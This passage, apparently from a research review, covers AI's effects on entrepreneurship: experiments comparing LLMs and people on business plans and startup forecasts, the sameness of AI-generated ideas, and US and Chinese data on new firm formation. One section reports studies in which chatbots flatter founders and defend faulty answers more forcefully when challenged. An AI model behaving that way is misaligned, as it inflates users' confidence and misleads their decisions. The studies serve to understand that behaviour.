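GiveDirectly found that the chatbot's answers about local markets and services, some of the information village traders need most, were less useful in more rural places. Its Kinyarwanda was often poor, and voice messages, which suit people who have trouble reading, were slow and unreliable.

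## Controlled comparisons of AI and people on business ideas, plans and judgement

A field experiment can show whether AI changed a business's results, but those results also depend on luck and on how well the owner carried out the AI's suggestions. To test the AI's own ideas and judgement, researchers give people and models the same task and compare how well they do. These comparisons are inexpensive, and researchers can repeat them with each new model, but most measure somebody's opinion of an idea rather than whether it made money.

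### Business plans written by GPT-3.5

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim ran two early tests for their 2024 paper on AI and strategy. The first used applications to a European accelerator that gives each startup it accepts €30,000, mentoring and office space. They removed incomplete applications and those in the local language from a set of 309, then randomly picked five that the accelerator had accepted and five that it had rejected.

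Each application described a problem, a solution, the market and a plan for reaching customers. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the founder's description of the problem and had it write the other three parts. They also used an LLM to correct the grammar and spelling in the founders' versions, so that careless mistakes would not affect the comparison.

In February 2024, 250 people in the United States with investing experience each rated all ten plans. Chance determined whether they saw the founder's or the AI's version of a plan, and nothing told them which it was. The AI versions scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average. Evaluators recommended accepting 57 percent of the founders' versions and about 62 percent of the AI versions. Nearly all of the gain came from the plans that the accelerator had rejected:

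| Difference between the AI's and the founder's version | Plans the accelerator rejected | Plans the accelerator accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | +0.29 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Evaluators who would accept the startup | +7 points | +3 points |
| Evaluators who wanted an introduction | +8 points | −2 points |
| Stated chance of investing | +5.9 points | −0.8 points |

Among the founders' own versions, the accepted plans scored 0.55 SD higher than the rejected ones. When GPT-3.5 wrote everything except the problem, the gap shrank by about half, to about 0.26 SD. A good part of the difference between accepted and rejected applications may therefore have come from the founder's choice of problem, or how well the founder described it.

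Each group had only five plans, so one or two unusual ones could account for much of this result. The 2,500 ratings make the result precise for these ten plans but provide little evidence about other plans.

This pattern seems to be the opposite of the one among Kenyan business owners, but here GPT-3.5 wrote complete plans, and nobody had to choose among suggestions or carry them out.

### Agreement with judges

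For the second test, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim had an LLM score 138 plans from a business school's startup competition. Three to five judges, mostly venture capitalists and angel investors, had already scored each plan. The LLM used the same ten criteria as the judges, and the researchers averaged its scores over three runs. These scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the judges' scores and accounted for about a quarter of their variation. Agreement was strongest on a plan's finances (0.57) and weakest on its innovativeness (0.21). The correlation was similar for plans submitted after the model's training data ended, so the model was probably not reproducing results it had been trained on.

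A founder who knows no investors could use such scores as a first opinion. But a high score doesn't show that the business would succeed, because evaluators only judge whether a few pages make sense. Customers usually never see the plan, and whether they buy depends on things its writer can only guess at, such as what rivals will charge. The evaluators in the first test also had no money at stake when they put their chance of investing in an AI-written plan at about 49 percent on average.

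An AI and a judge can also agree because they make the same mistake. If the judges' scores correlated at 0.2 with later success, and the AI picked up only what the judges picked up, its scores would correlate at only about 0.1.

Like prototypes that are easy to build, AI-written plans could even make judging harder, because a clear and complete plan is no longer much evidence that the founder spent weeks studying the market.

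### Leakage in forecasts of success

A stricter test is to have an AI predict which ventures will succeed and then check its predictions. Old startups are convenient for this because their outcomes are known, but those outcomes may be in the model's training text, a problem researchers call leakage. For example, a 2025 model could recognise Airbnb from a description of its 2008 business and predict its success without judging the idea, because it was trained on thousands of articles about the company.

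Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, illustrates leakage with four LLMs' predictions of the outcomes of 675 late-stage cancer trials. On the 136 trials whose status became final after GPT-5.5's training data ended, the LLMs' scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) warns that leakage can also come from less obvious sources, such as hidden instructions from a model's supplier that mention current events, and documents that quote share prices, from which a model can infer what investors expect.

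One remedy is to disguise the ventures. For *VCBench*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) collected 9,000 profiles of founders, mostly of American companies started between 2010 and 2018, and removed names, employers, places and dates. A model with web search could identify 77 percent of a sample of successful founders before these details were removed and 15 percent afterwards. A model without web search could identify about 1 percent afterwards.

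Nine LLMs then predicted which founders had built a company that sold or went public for more than $500 million, or raised more than that. Nine percent of all the founders had done so, as had 29 percent of those GPT-4o picked. Chen and colleagues compare the LLMs with leading venture capital firms. At the earliest stage, 5.6 percent of the startups these firms pick succeed on this scale, compared with 1.9 percent of all startups.

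The 29 percent and the 5.6 percent are not comparable, because successes are nearly five times as common in the dataset as in reality. Of 10,000 real startups, 190 would succeed. With the same error rates, GPT-4o would pick about 31 of those and about 380 failures, so roughly 7 percent of its picks would succeed, which is still a little better than the leading firms. But those firms can invest only in startups that want their money, and the dataset excludes middling cases, such as a startup sold for $50 million, which probably makes it easier to tell successes from failures.

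Disguising founders also can't remove every kind of hindsight. A model may favour an industry because its training text covers how well that industry did in the 2010s, even if it can't identify any founder. *PHBench* (2026) tests whether LLMs can predict which products launched on Product Hunt will lead to a large funding round. It hides product names and rounds vote counts, but these steps can't remove every kind of hindsight either.

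### Forecasts made before the outcome was known

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) avoided leakage by using ventures whose results did not exist yet. It studied 30 American technology projects still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where people pay in advance for products that founders hope to make. All 30 had launched after the models' training data ended. The researchers collected every forecast between 31 October and 2 November 2025 and put them in a public archive before the results were known.

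The forecasters read 500-word summaries that left out the project's name, the money raised so far and backers' comments. About 20 LLMs each compared every pair of projects in both orders and predicted which would raise more, making 870 predictions each. The same comparisons were split among 346 managers. Three investors with business school training each ranked all 30 projects on paper, while being filmed and without using any technology.

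The projects went on to raise between $10 and $481,926. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means one no better than guessing. The last column shows how much a forecaster's top five picks raised, as a share of what the actual top five raised.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best LLM) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
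| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

Gemini's lead over the managers in the ranking is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). The researchers also identified the best model only after seeing the results, which tends to overstate its performance. Still, most of the GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so the result doesn't depend on one model's lucky score. Some leading models did not do well, including Anthropic's Claude models, which ranked near the bottom of the LLMs.

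The managers ranked most projects badly, but together they found the big earners about as well as the best LLMs did. An investor who backs five projects cares mainly about finding the big earners.

Combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. A repeat of the test with 26 other projects and no human forecasters gave lower correlations, partly because many of the projects raised almost nothing and were hard to tell apart. The leading models from the first test were again among the best.

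This is the best evidence so far that LLMs can judge new ventures, and the models it used are already a year old. Kickstarter funding is closer to a market test than a judge's score is, because backers spend their own money. But a founder can raise $400,000 and then fail to make the product. The task also suits LLMs, because 500 words can convey much of a gadget's appeal, while a new hair salon depends more on its location and stylists. Lu and colleagues describe one other test with a real outcome, in which Kleinert and Urbig (2026) found that AI evaluations distinguished startups that later raised funds from those that didn't.

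### Good ideas that resemble one another

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared product ideas from GPT-4 with 200 ideas that MBA students had produced in 2021, before ChatGPT. GPT-4 got the same assignment as the students, which was to propose a product for college students that could sell for $50 or less. College-age Americans then rated how likely they were to buy each product.

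The students' ideas scored 40 percent on average and GPT-4's scored 46 percent, or 49 percent when the researchers first showed it six good examples. The gap was wider among the 40 best ideas, of which GPT-4 produced 35. This matters more than the average because a founder needs only one good idea. Better writing doesn't explain the result, because using an LLM to rewrite the students' ideas in GPT-4's style barely changed their ratings.

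But GPT-4's ideas were more alike than the students'. Terwiesch and colleagues measured how close each pair of ideas was in meaning, on a scale where unrelated ideas score near 0 and identical ones score 1. A pair such as an adjustable book holder and an adjustable laptop stand scores high. The average was 0.22 for the students' ideas and more than 0.41 for GPT-4's. They also reanalysed data from three earlier studies and again found that the AI ideas were more alike.

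AI can hurt founders by making their ideas more alike, even if it also makes each idea better. Suppose 100 founders each pursue an idea, and a hit is worth $1 million, split equally among everyone who pursued it. Without AI, they have 100 different ideas, each with a 5 percent chance of being a hit, so each founder can expect $50,000 on average. With AI, each idea's chance doubles to 10 percent, but the founders have only 20 different ideas, with five people pursuing each. A hit then pays each of them $200,000, so the average falls to $20,000. A founder who ignores the AI and pursues an unusual idea with a 5 percent chance can still expect $50,000, because she doesn't have to share the $1 million.

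As with other effects of competition, this matters less for local businesses, such as two bakeries in different towns.

Newer models generally produce more varied ideas. The best ones released by early 2025 came much closer to matching the variety of the students' ideas, and a pool of ideas from four companies' models was about as varied as theirs. However, OpenAI's o3-mini, released in January 2025, produced less varied ideas than the original GPT-4, and many of them were desk organisers.

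These figures also come from asking a model for 100 ideas at a time. When Terwiesch and colleagues started a new session for each idea, variety fell sharply. Separate sessions are closer to what happens when 100 founders each ask a chatbot for a business idea. The drop in variety may help explain why launches on Product Hunt became more alike after ChatGPT's release, even though each founder could have got a varied list.

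Founders can avoid some of this by giving the model something of their own. Adding a random type of customer, such as a nursing student who works nights, or a design constraint made the ideas more varied. Giving the AI a problem that a student had identified and asking for a different solution worked particularly well. The accelerator test also suggested that much of a plan's value came from the problem the founder had identified. If so, AI helps people who have noticed a need that others missed, perhaps through years in a trade, more than it helps people who ask it what business to start.

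### Can a model trained on past text think of a contrarian business?

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim describe an argument by Felin and Holweg (2024) that LLMs tend to reproduce widely accepted views because they learn to predict the next word from text that people have already written. But a founder who wants unusually high profits has to act on a belief that most people reject, because otherwise somebody would already have acted on it. The evidence for such a belief often doesn't exist until the founder builds the product and tries to sell it.

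When Airbnb started in 2008, a reasonable person who had read everything in print would have concluded that people don't want strangers sleeping in their homes. The founders needed a theory of what would make people accept this, and they had to test it. Felin and Holweg argue that a model trained on the text of the time could not have formed the theory or recognised its value.

One reply is that new ideas are often combinations of old ones, and an LLM has more old ones to combine than any founder. The product ideas give this some support, because Terwiesch and colleagues found that GPT-4 and the students produced the same number of ideas that were above the median for both novelty and buyers' interest. The rest of GPT-4's popular ideas tended to be familiar, and the rest of the students' novel ideas tended to be unpopular.

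Another reply is that people can ask an LLM for objections. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim asked GPT-4 to criticise a plan for a new business school, and it produced 15 reasonable objections that an employee might hesitate to raise with the boss. But listing objections is easier than coming up with a better plan.

A more radical reply is that good predictions may not need a theory. Speech recognition improved when engineers relied less on linguists' rules and more on statistics. If business works the same way, theories may just be an aid for people who can't process enough data. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim leave this open, since scientists have plenty of data and still use theories to decide which experiments to run.

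The Kickstarter forecasts count against the simplest version of the objection, because the LLMs judged products that were not in their training text. But a person had already thought of each product and explained why people would want it. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde accept that their task may not have required much new theory. In their second set of projects, the two that raised the most money were a camera with built-in AI and a machine that makes drinking water from air. Both are ambitious, but buyers did not have to accept an idea that most people think is foolish.

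So the evidence supports Felin and Holweg's view of what LLMs usually produce, but it doesn't show that LLMs can't produce a contrarian theory. A proper test would need ventures that nearly every expert dismissed but that succeeded. Such ventures are rare, and it takes years to know whether one has succeeded.

The objection could matter more once investors use LLMs to screen startups. In the Kickstarter study, most of the GPT-5 models ranked the projects similarly, with correlations of 0.80 or more, while the investors often disagreed with one another. Disagreement helps founders with unusual ideas. If five investors each have a 20 percent chance of saying yes and decide independently, a founder has a 67 percent chance of at least one yes, compared with 20 percent if all five follow the same model. Better forecasts could therefore raise investors' returns while still shutting out some of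 the most original founders.

But most founders don't need a contrarian theory. A plumber who starts a firm in a growing suburb can do well with a conventional plan.

### Over-reliance, flattery and persuasion

LLMs made the Kickstarter forecasts alone, but a founder has to read an AI's opinion and judge it. Kanis and colleagues (2026) studied this by having people evaluate startups under time pressure. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde report that using an LLM changed how broadly and deeply people thought about the decision but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate. Lu and colleagues add that it gave people more information than they could handle. A model that forecasts well by itself may therefore be little help to a founder who has to read a long analysis and decide quickly.

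Flattery makes AI advice harder to judge. Lu and colleagues describe three experiments by M. Cheng and colleagues (2026) in which flattering replies made people more convinced they were right and more trusting of the AI. D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) found a similar loop among entrepreneurs. The entrepreneurs' beliefs about their ventures shaped what they asked, and the answers strengthened those beliefs.

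Flattery makes praise less informative. Suppose a founder thinks her idea has a 20 percent chance of being good. A candid friend praises 90 percent of good ideas and 30 percent of bad ones, so the friend's praise should raise her estimate to 43 percent. A chatbot that praises 95 percent of good ideas and 85 percent of bad ones should raise it only to 22 percent. But she may give the chatbot's praise the same weight as the friend's. If she needs at least a 25 percent chance that the idea is good to justify leaving her job, that mistake would lead her to resign.

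Checking the AI's answers by arguing with it may not help much. Randazzo and colleagues (2025), also in the review by Lu and colleagues, found that when professionals questioned an AI's output, its replies defended the original answer, and more forcefully the more the professionals pushed back. A founder can meet both this problem and flattery, although the two seem contradictory. A chatbot may praise the founder's plan and then defend its own faulty estimate of the market. Either way, the founder becomes more confident without having learned anything from a customer.

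Fernandes and colleagues (2026) found that AI can improve people's performance without improving their ability to assess it, so they may overestimate what they could do alone. A founder who does this could struggle to answer an investor's questions about the financial model without AI.

Most participants in these experiments had less at stake than a founder and less reason to check the AI's advice, so the effects could be quite different in a real business. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde report that Camuffo and colleagues (2026) found that how likely people were to examine an AI's advice critically also depended on whether they used a general chatbot or a more structured "copilot".

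Founders can copy some of that structure. In the Kickstarter study, each LLM compared two anonymous projects in both orders and had to pick one. A founder who asks "Is my idea good?" has none of those safeguards. She could instead describe her idea as a stranger's, put it beside a rival's and ask which will sell more. The answer would probably be more candid, but she would still have to be willing to act on it if her idea lost.

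## Data on new firm formation in the United States and China

The experiments in Kenya and at INSEAD tested how AI affects people who already run a business. Researchers use official records to study whether AI also leads more people to start one. These records can count a business as new when someone has done little more than complete a form.

### What an American business application is

The monthly American figure on new businesses that makes the news is the number of applications for an Employer Identification Number, a tax number for businesses. Every business with employees needs one, as does a new partnership or corporation without employees. Many self-employed people also get one to open a business bank account. Some applicants take no further steps to start a business.

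The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release* reports 501,609 seasonally adjusted business applications for October 2026, 6 percent fewer than in September. The bureau expects 27,867 of them, or about one in 18, to lead to a business with a payroll within a year. *Americans Just Filed 500,000 New Business Applications for the 7th Straight Month* (Duprey, 2026) reports that only 34,131 of the applicants planned to pay wages.

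U.S. business applications averaged about 292,000 a month in 2018 and 2019, and the monthly average since January 2025 is about 70 percent higher. Duprey calls AI the most likely reason, but most of the rise came before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Applications jumped during the pandemic, and the sector figures for October 2022 in *Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026) add up to about 419,000.

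Applications then did not grow for two years. In January 2025 there were about 386,000, fewer than before ChatGPT's release. By September 2025 they had risen by a third, to about 514,000. If AI caused this boom, the tools of 2025, such as app builders and coding agents, probably contributed more than the original chatbot.

### Applications in sectors with high and low exposure

If AI encourages people to start businesses, applications should grow fastest in the sectors where it can do most of the work. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, found this pattern, according to PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026). Gallacher gives the figures by sector, using an exposure index that runs from about −2 for the least exposed to 2 for the most exposed. These are some of the 19 sectors:

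| Sector | Exposure | Applications, October 2022 | Applications, March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 2.04 | 18,100 | 19,300 | +6.7% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | 1.71 | 52,600 | 76,700 | +45.8% |
| Information | 1.11 | 8,200 | 11,400 | +38.3% |
| Health care and social assistance | 0.59 | 25,100 | 33,100 | +31.8% |
| Retail | −0.05 | 69,900 | 77,200 | +10.4% |
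| Transport and warehousing | −0.95 | 36,100 | 32,400 | −10.3% |
| Construction | −1.10 | 42,900 | 46,000 | +7.1% |
| Farming, forestry and fishing | −2.00 | 4,700 | 3,900 | −17.0% |

Across all 19 sectors, each additional point of exposure was associated with about 15 percentage points more growth. Professional services, which include consultants, designers and programmers, account for about 24,000 of the net rise of 59,000 applications a month. Finance, the most exposed sector, is the clearest exception because it barely grew.

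The gap between exposed and unexposed sectors appeared briefly in early 2023, came back in the spring of 2024, and was still growing in March 2026. When Gallacher treats everything after ChatGPT's release as one period, the estimated effect is about 5 percent per point of exposure, which could easily be due to chance. The case for an AI effect on applications therefore depends on the last two years of data.

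By contrast, applications from people who plan to pay wages have fallen, though less in more exposed sectors. Gallacher's estimates imply that between October 2022 and March 2026 they fell by about 28 percent in a sector with an exposure of zero and by about 9 percent in one as exposed as professional services. Most of the additional applicants probably expect to work alone.

When Gallacher wrote, the Census Bureau had not yet published counts of how many applicants after 2022 went on to hire employees. The figures for those years are therefore projections, based on a model of how earlier applicants became employers. If AI now lets founders manage without staff, the model will predict too many employers.

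### New firms in industries where people use AI

In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) measure industries' exposure to AI by its actual use. Anthropic publishes data on how often users of its model, Claude, ask for help with each of about 19,000 work tasks. Bena and colleagues used the December 2024 figures to score each industry according to its mix of occupations. More than half of all industries score close to zero. The paper compares industries with scores above and below the median.

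This avoids guessing what AI might be able to do. But usage measured two years after ChatGPT's release may partly reflect the boom it is supposed to explain, because new software startups ask Claude many questions about software. The problem is probably small, since older indices that don't rely on usage rank industries in much the same order.

The table shows how the more exposed industries changed relative to the less exposed ones.

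| Outcome | Relative change | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Business applications | +3.8% | Census Bureau, about 20 broad sectors |
| New firms | over +20% | Business directory, narrow industries |
| Employees per startup at the end of its founding year | about −25% | Crunchbase and LinkedIn |
| Employment in firms less than two years old | +7.4% | Census Bureau workforce data |
| Average monthly earnings in those firms | about +5% | Census Bureau workforce data |

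The 20 percent figure, which has attracted the most attention, is a difference between two groups of industries, not a 20 percent increase in the country's new firms. The method seems to count every industry equally, so an industry that goes from 10 new firms to 12 would count as much as one that goes from 10,000 to 12,000. The estimate for applications may be smaller partly because a broad sector mixes industries that use AI heavily with others that hardly use it. The data also include applications from people who never start a business.

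The figures in the table also describe different firms. The 25 percent fall in size comes from startups listed on Crunchbase, a database that venture capital investors use, while the 7.4 percent rise in employment covers young firms of every kind. If the same group of firms grew 20 percent in number and shrank 25 percent in average size, its employment would fall by 10 percent. For new firms in general, 20 percent more firms and 7.4 percent more jobs would imply a fall in average size of about 10 percent.

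All the additional firms started out smaller than the median for their industry, and the number of larger entrants didn't change. The rise in earnings may come from a change in the mix of jobs. Software developers' share of staff at the Crunchbase startups rose from 6.6 to 11.3 percent, and replacing an office manager with a developer increases a firm's average pay even if nobody gets a raise.

The increase in new firms was also larger outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the three states with the most venture capital, and in counties with few workers who specialised in the industry. This is some of the better evidence that AI has widened access to entrepreneurship, at least geographically, but it doesn't show how much the founders in those places earn.

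AI also gave founders new products and services to sell, which explains part of the increase separately from cheaper launches. Bena and colleagues call a startup "AI-native" if its product or service depends on generative AI. Among startups founded in 2023 or later whose websites gave enough information to classify them, 42.8 percent met this definition. Very few AI-native startups build their own models, and only about 5 percent depend little on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These suppliers could therefore take back some of the founders' gains by raising prices or launching competing products.

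### Who the new American founders are

Bena and colleagues found LinkedIn profiles for the founders of about a third of the Crunchbase startups. After 2022, founders in exposed industries were more likely to have worked in occupations where people use AI a lot. They mentioned skills in AI and machine learning about twice as often as before, and mentioned fundraising, management and sales less. Some of the increase in AI skills is probably due to fashion, since anyone who started a company in 2023 had a reason to put "AI" in their profile.

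Their work histories are harder to embellish. They were less likely than earlier founders to have been managers, and they had slightly less formal education, by about a fifth of a step on a six-step scale from high school to doctorate. But they had worked for about as many years and had earned about as much. The share of women didn't change.

So the newcomers in this group look like technical specialists who hadn't yet reached management. This widens access to entrepreneurship somewhat, because an engineer who has never raised money can now start a company more easily. But the wider access doesn't extend to people without marketable skills, and Crunchbase covers few of the businesses they might start, such as salons and food stalls.

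### The Chicago study and its three explanations

*When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, studies the same question as Marchesi and Tang's earlier work and, like it, scores industries by how much AI can help with starting a firm. LLMs produced the scores from entrepreneurship handbooks, business guides and case studies, and the dissertation checks them against a survey of 582 new American entrepreneurs. Firm formation rose by over 10 percent after ChatGPT's release in industries where AI could help more.

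The dissertation tests three explanations for the increase: AI might make it cheaper to test a business idea, investors might have moved their money into these industries, or AI might supply skills that founders lack. It reports evidence only for the first. The increase was concentrated in industries where AI is helpful and where founders need to experiment a lot before they know what works.

The dissertation concludes that cheaper experiments disproportionately benefit founders of high ability. If AI mainly filled gaps in people's skills, it should help the least skilled most, but evidence for that explanation is lacking. The conclusion about ability rests partly on the new firms, which were more likely to survive, grew faster and attracted more educated workers. This evidence is indirect, because good ideas or good timing can also produce good firms.

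The higher survival rate is also surprising, since the simple entry model predicts a lower success rate when launching a firm gets cheaper. One possible reason is that AI lets people test an idea before they register a company. Suppose that without AI, 20 people register firms and eight of the firms survive, a rate of 40 percent. With AI, 40 people test their ideas. Fifteen find that nobody wants what they planned to sell and give up, and the other 25 register firms, of which 12 survive. The survival rate rises to 48 percent, although only 30 percent of those who tested an idea succeeded. The 15 who gave up don't appear in the records, and they may have lost a few weekends of work rather than their savings.

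### Five more firms per neighbourhood in China

Cai and colleagues had richer data than any of the American studies, with the date and address of 12.8 million firms that registered in China between 2021 and 2024. They left out "individual businesses", the simplest legal form for a sole trader, so their count is narrower than the American one.

The researchers had no data on who used AI, so they used the locations of AI patent owners as a substitute. They divided the map into 166,156 hexagons of about 5 square kilometres each, roughly the size of a neighbourhood, and located the owners of AI patents filed between 2010 and 2019. About 6 percent of the hexagons had at least one such patent. The researchers assume that people in these "high-AI" areas knew more about AI and could use it sooner. They compared high-AI areas with others in the same city during the same quarter, which removes the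 effect of anything that changed across a whole city.

After ChatGPT's release, high-AI areas gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others. With 10,183 high-AI areas and eight quarters, this comes to

$$5.038 \times 10{,}183 \times 8 \approx 410{,}000$$

additional firms, or 6.0 percent of the 6.87 million that registered in China in that period.

The average across all areas is also about five new firms per quarter, but this doesn't mean that AI doubled the number in high-AI areas, because most of them are in big cities, where far more firms register than average.

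The 6.0 percent figure also assumes that AI had no effect in the areas without patents. If AI helped founders there too, the figure is too low. It is too high if some founders simply chose an address in a technology park over one a few streets away, because those firms would have existed anyway. The estimate also depends heavily on a few very busy areas. When Cai and colleagues capped extreme values, it fell from 5.0 firms to between 2.5 and 3.7, which would reduce the 6.0 percent to about 3 to 4.4 percent.

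| Outcome | Change in high-AI areas relative to others |
|---|---|
| New firms per quarter | +5.0 |
| Small firms (registered capital under 1 million yuan) | +7.7 |
| Large firms | −3.1 |
| Founders who had started another firm in the past three years | −0.4 percentage points, from about 27.5% |
| Shareholders per firm | −0.02, from 1.51 |
| Executives per firm | −0.016, from 2.03 |

Retail, business services, and "technology promotion and application services" account for about two-thirds of the increase. Software and IT services show no clear change, although coding is one of LLMs' strongest skills. Cai and colleagues infer from the overall pattern that AI gave more help to firms that apply it than to firms that develop it.

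### A boom in small firms, not large ones

The fall in large firms is the least expected result. Part of it may come from people who would have started a large firm and now start a small one. Among founders who had started a firm before, those in high-AI areas became more likely to start their new firm with less capital than their last one.

But "small" and "large" refer to registered capital, the amount that shareholders promise to invest, often over several years. A founder can promise 2 million yuan and run a tiny business, so the decline may reflect smaller promises as well as smaller firms.

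Hui Chen, an economist at MIT who commented on the work of Cai and colleagues, estimates that the national shift from large to small firms corresponds to a fall in new registered capital of about 1.2 trillion yuan a year, compared with total private investment of 25 trillion in 2024. The estimate assumes that a small firm registers 0.5 million yuan and a large one 2 million. Chen asks whether AI is replacing ambitious startups with marginal ones. The estimate covers the whole national decline, and AI may have caused only part of it.

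*AI as Cofounder* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a presentation of the same research, describes AI as an equaliser that helps first-time founders most. The result is in that direction, but the change is tiny. In high-AI areas, about four fewer founders in every 1,000 had recently started another firm before their current one. This share fell more among founders of small firms, by about 25 per 1,000, and rose slightly among founders of large firms. Founders whose last firm was more than three years old also count as first-time founders.

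Chen points out another problem with the idea of AI as an equaliser. Its effect appeared mainly where AI experts already worked, which is odd if AI makes expertise unnecessary. Those experts may have adopted AI first, or founders without technical training may still need an expert nearby. Either way, the early gains went to places that already had an advantage.

### How ChatGPT could matter where it was not on offer

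OpenAI didn't officially offer ChatGPT in mainland China. Cai and colleagues argue that its release still mattered there, because some developers and firms accessed it through foreign accounts or proxies, and others learned from news coverage what such tools could do. Chinese companies then launched their own tools between early 2023 and mid-2024, including Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Qwen.

This is plausible for the later part of the period, when a shopkeeper could use a Chinese chatbot on an ordinary phone. In the first months, only people with some technical knowledge or foreign contacts are likely to have had regular access, which could explain why firm formation rose first in high-AI areas. But the study has no data showing that the new founders used AI, so its estimate includes the effects of everything that began to favour these areas in late 2022.

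Government support is one possible explanation. Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and other cities introduced subsidies for cloud computing and digital startups in 2023. Comparing areas within the same city accounts for a subsidy that everyone in Shanghai could get, but not for one that went mainly to firms in its technology parks. Cai and colleagues also compared each high-AI area with the five nearest areas without AI patents and still found 4.3 more firms per quarter, but this comparison has the same problem, since a technology park would benefit from such a subsidy more than the housing next to it.

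A more basic problem is that the estimates measure changes in the number of firms instead of percentage changes. Suppose a central district registers 40 small firms a quarter and an outlying one registers four. If small firms become 20 percent more common everywhere, for reasons unrelated to AI, the central district gains eight and the outlying one gains 0.8. The estimated effect of AI would then be about seven firms a quarter. Small-firm registrations did rise sharply nationwide, from 2.01 million in the roughly two years before ChatGPT's release to 3.53 million in the roughly two years after it.

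Cai and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations by repeating the analysis for areas with unusually many non-AI patents. They found almost no effect there, which is reassuring. Chen objects that this test isn't strict enough because it uses the top quarter of areas, while only 6 percent of areas have an AI patent. The areas with AI patents may still be the country's main innovation districts, where many things changed at once.

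### Other events in late 2022

The American studies have a similar weakness, because factors other than AI may also have favoured computer-based work after the autumn of 2022.

Remote work is the hardest alternative to exclude, since the jobs that people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI can help with. Suitability for remote work and AI exposure have a correlation of 0.91 across Gallacher's 19 sectors. When Gallacher includes both in an analysis of 82 narrower industries, an industry's suitability for remote work predicts the growth in applications and its AI exposure no longer does. Gallacher argues that remote work is almost a by-product of AI exposure, because both depend on working at a computer. That explains why the two are hard to separate, but it doesn't show which one led people to start firms. The timing fits AI better, since remote work took off in 2020 and the gap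 between sectors widened mainly from 2024.

Interest rates could matter too. The Federal Reserve raised them sharply in 2022 and 2023. Farming, construction and trucking need expensive equipment, so more expensive loans probably discouraged founders in those industries more than consultants. Those industries are also among the least exposed to AI, so part of the gap might come from fewer new trucking firms rather than more new consultancies. Applications in transport and warehousing did fall by 10 percent. But China's central bank was cutting rates in the same years, so higher rates can't explain both countries' results.

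Bena and colleagues tested whether exposed industries were only recovering from the pandemic. They grouped industries by how many firms had closed in 2020 and 2021 and let each group follow its own trend, and the results barely changed. They also found no sign that exposed industries pulled ahead before late 2022. Gallacher found the same for broad sectors, but when industries were defined more narrowly, the exposed ones had pulled ahead for a time in 2020.

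None of the three American estimates is strong alone, but all three link AI exposure to more new firms, using different measures of exposure and different counts of firms. Gupta and colleagues also report more new firms. AI has probably increased firm formation in exposed American industries, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. The Chinese estimate adds some support, mainly for small firms.

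### Opportunity or lost jobs

People may start firms because they see an opportunity or because they have lost their jobs, and only the first group has clearly gained. Technology companies laid off many people in late 2022 and 2023, while ChatGPT was spreading, so either group could account for a rise in new software firms.

Bena and colleagues found that, after 2022, founders in exposed industries were more likely to have come from the fastest-growing tenth of employers, but no more likely to have come from the fastest-shrinking tenth. They were also no more likely to take a pay cut when they started their firm. These findings suggest that most of them started firms to pursue an opportunity.

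This evidence has gaps. A growing company can still dismiss workers, and the data cover founders of Crunchbase startups, who probably had better options than most people who apply for a tax number. Marchesi and Tang also found that American workers in occupations suited to AI became more likely to enter self-employment after ChatGPT's release, which fits either explanation. A programmer might become self-employed because AI makes it easier to serve clients alone or because employers are hiring fewer programmers.

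If AI were pushing large numbers of people into business, the effect should be visible in the labour market. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that AI's effects on employment so far appear small and mixed. Gupta and colleagues found that workers who lost their jobs at exposed startups were unemployed for longer and moved to lower-paid jobs, but these workers seem too few to explain an extra 100,000 or more business applications a month since January 2025.

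Fear of losing a job could affect many more people. Duprey notes that unemployment was only 4.1 percent in October 2026, while a leading index of consumer confidence had fallen from 53.6 to 48.0 in a year. He suggests that people who still have jobs are using AI to start earning a second income cheaply. This would explain why so few applicants plan to hire, but he has no data on their motives.

The two accounts may describe different people at different times. The best evidence for opportunity comes from startups founded by the end of 2024, before the sharp rise in applications.

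### Whether the new firms survive

More new firms could mean more successful founders or just more people losing their savings. The Chicago dissertation found that survival improved, where Marchesi and Tang's early finding was no change in closures. This is the most encouraging result so far, but it covers only the firms' first few years. Chen asks for evidence on survival, sales and employment. Cai and colleagues' main results cover only registration, but their records list whether each firm is still operating, so a study of Chinese survival rates should be possible.

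Survival is also a weaker sign of success than it used to be. A restaurant that loses money has to close because it can't pay its rent and staff. A one-person business whose only costs are a website and an AI subscription can earn almost nothing and stay open for years.

Gallacher expects that answering the question properly for the United States will require the Census Bureau's confidential records, which follow firms from year to year. But those records cover only businesses with employees, so most of the people behind the boom will not appear in them.

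## Data on product launches and the founder's own expertise

Official records of new firms seldom show whether a founder can program or has managed anyone. The launch site Product Hunt lists the people behind each new product, and many of them have public career histories. Cao and Bhatia combined the launch listings with these histories to find out which founders gained from AI coding tools.

### How the study sorted categories and founders

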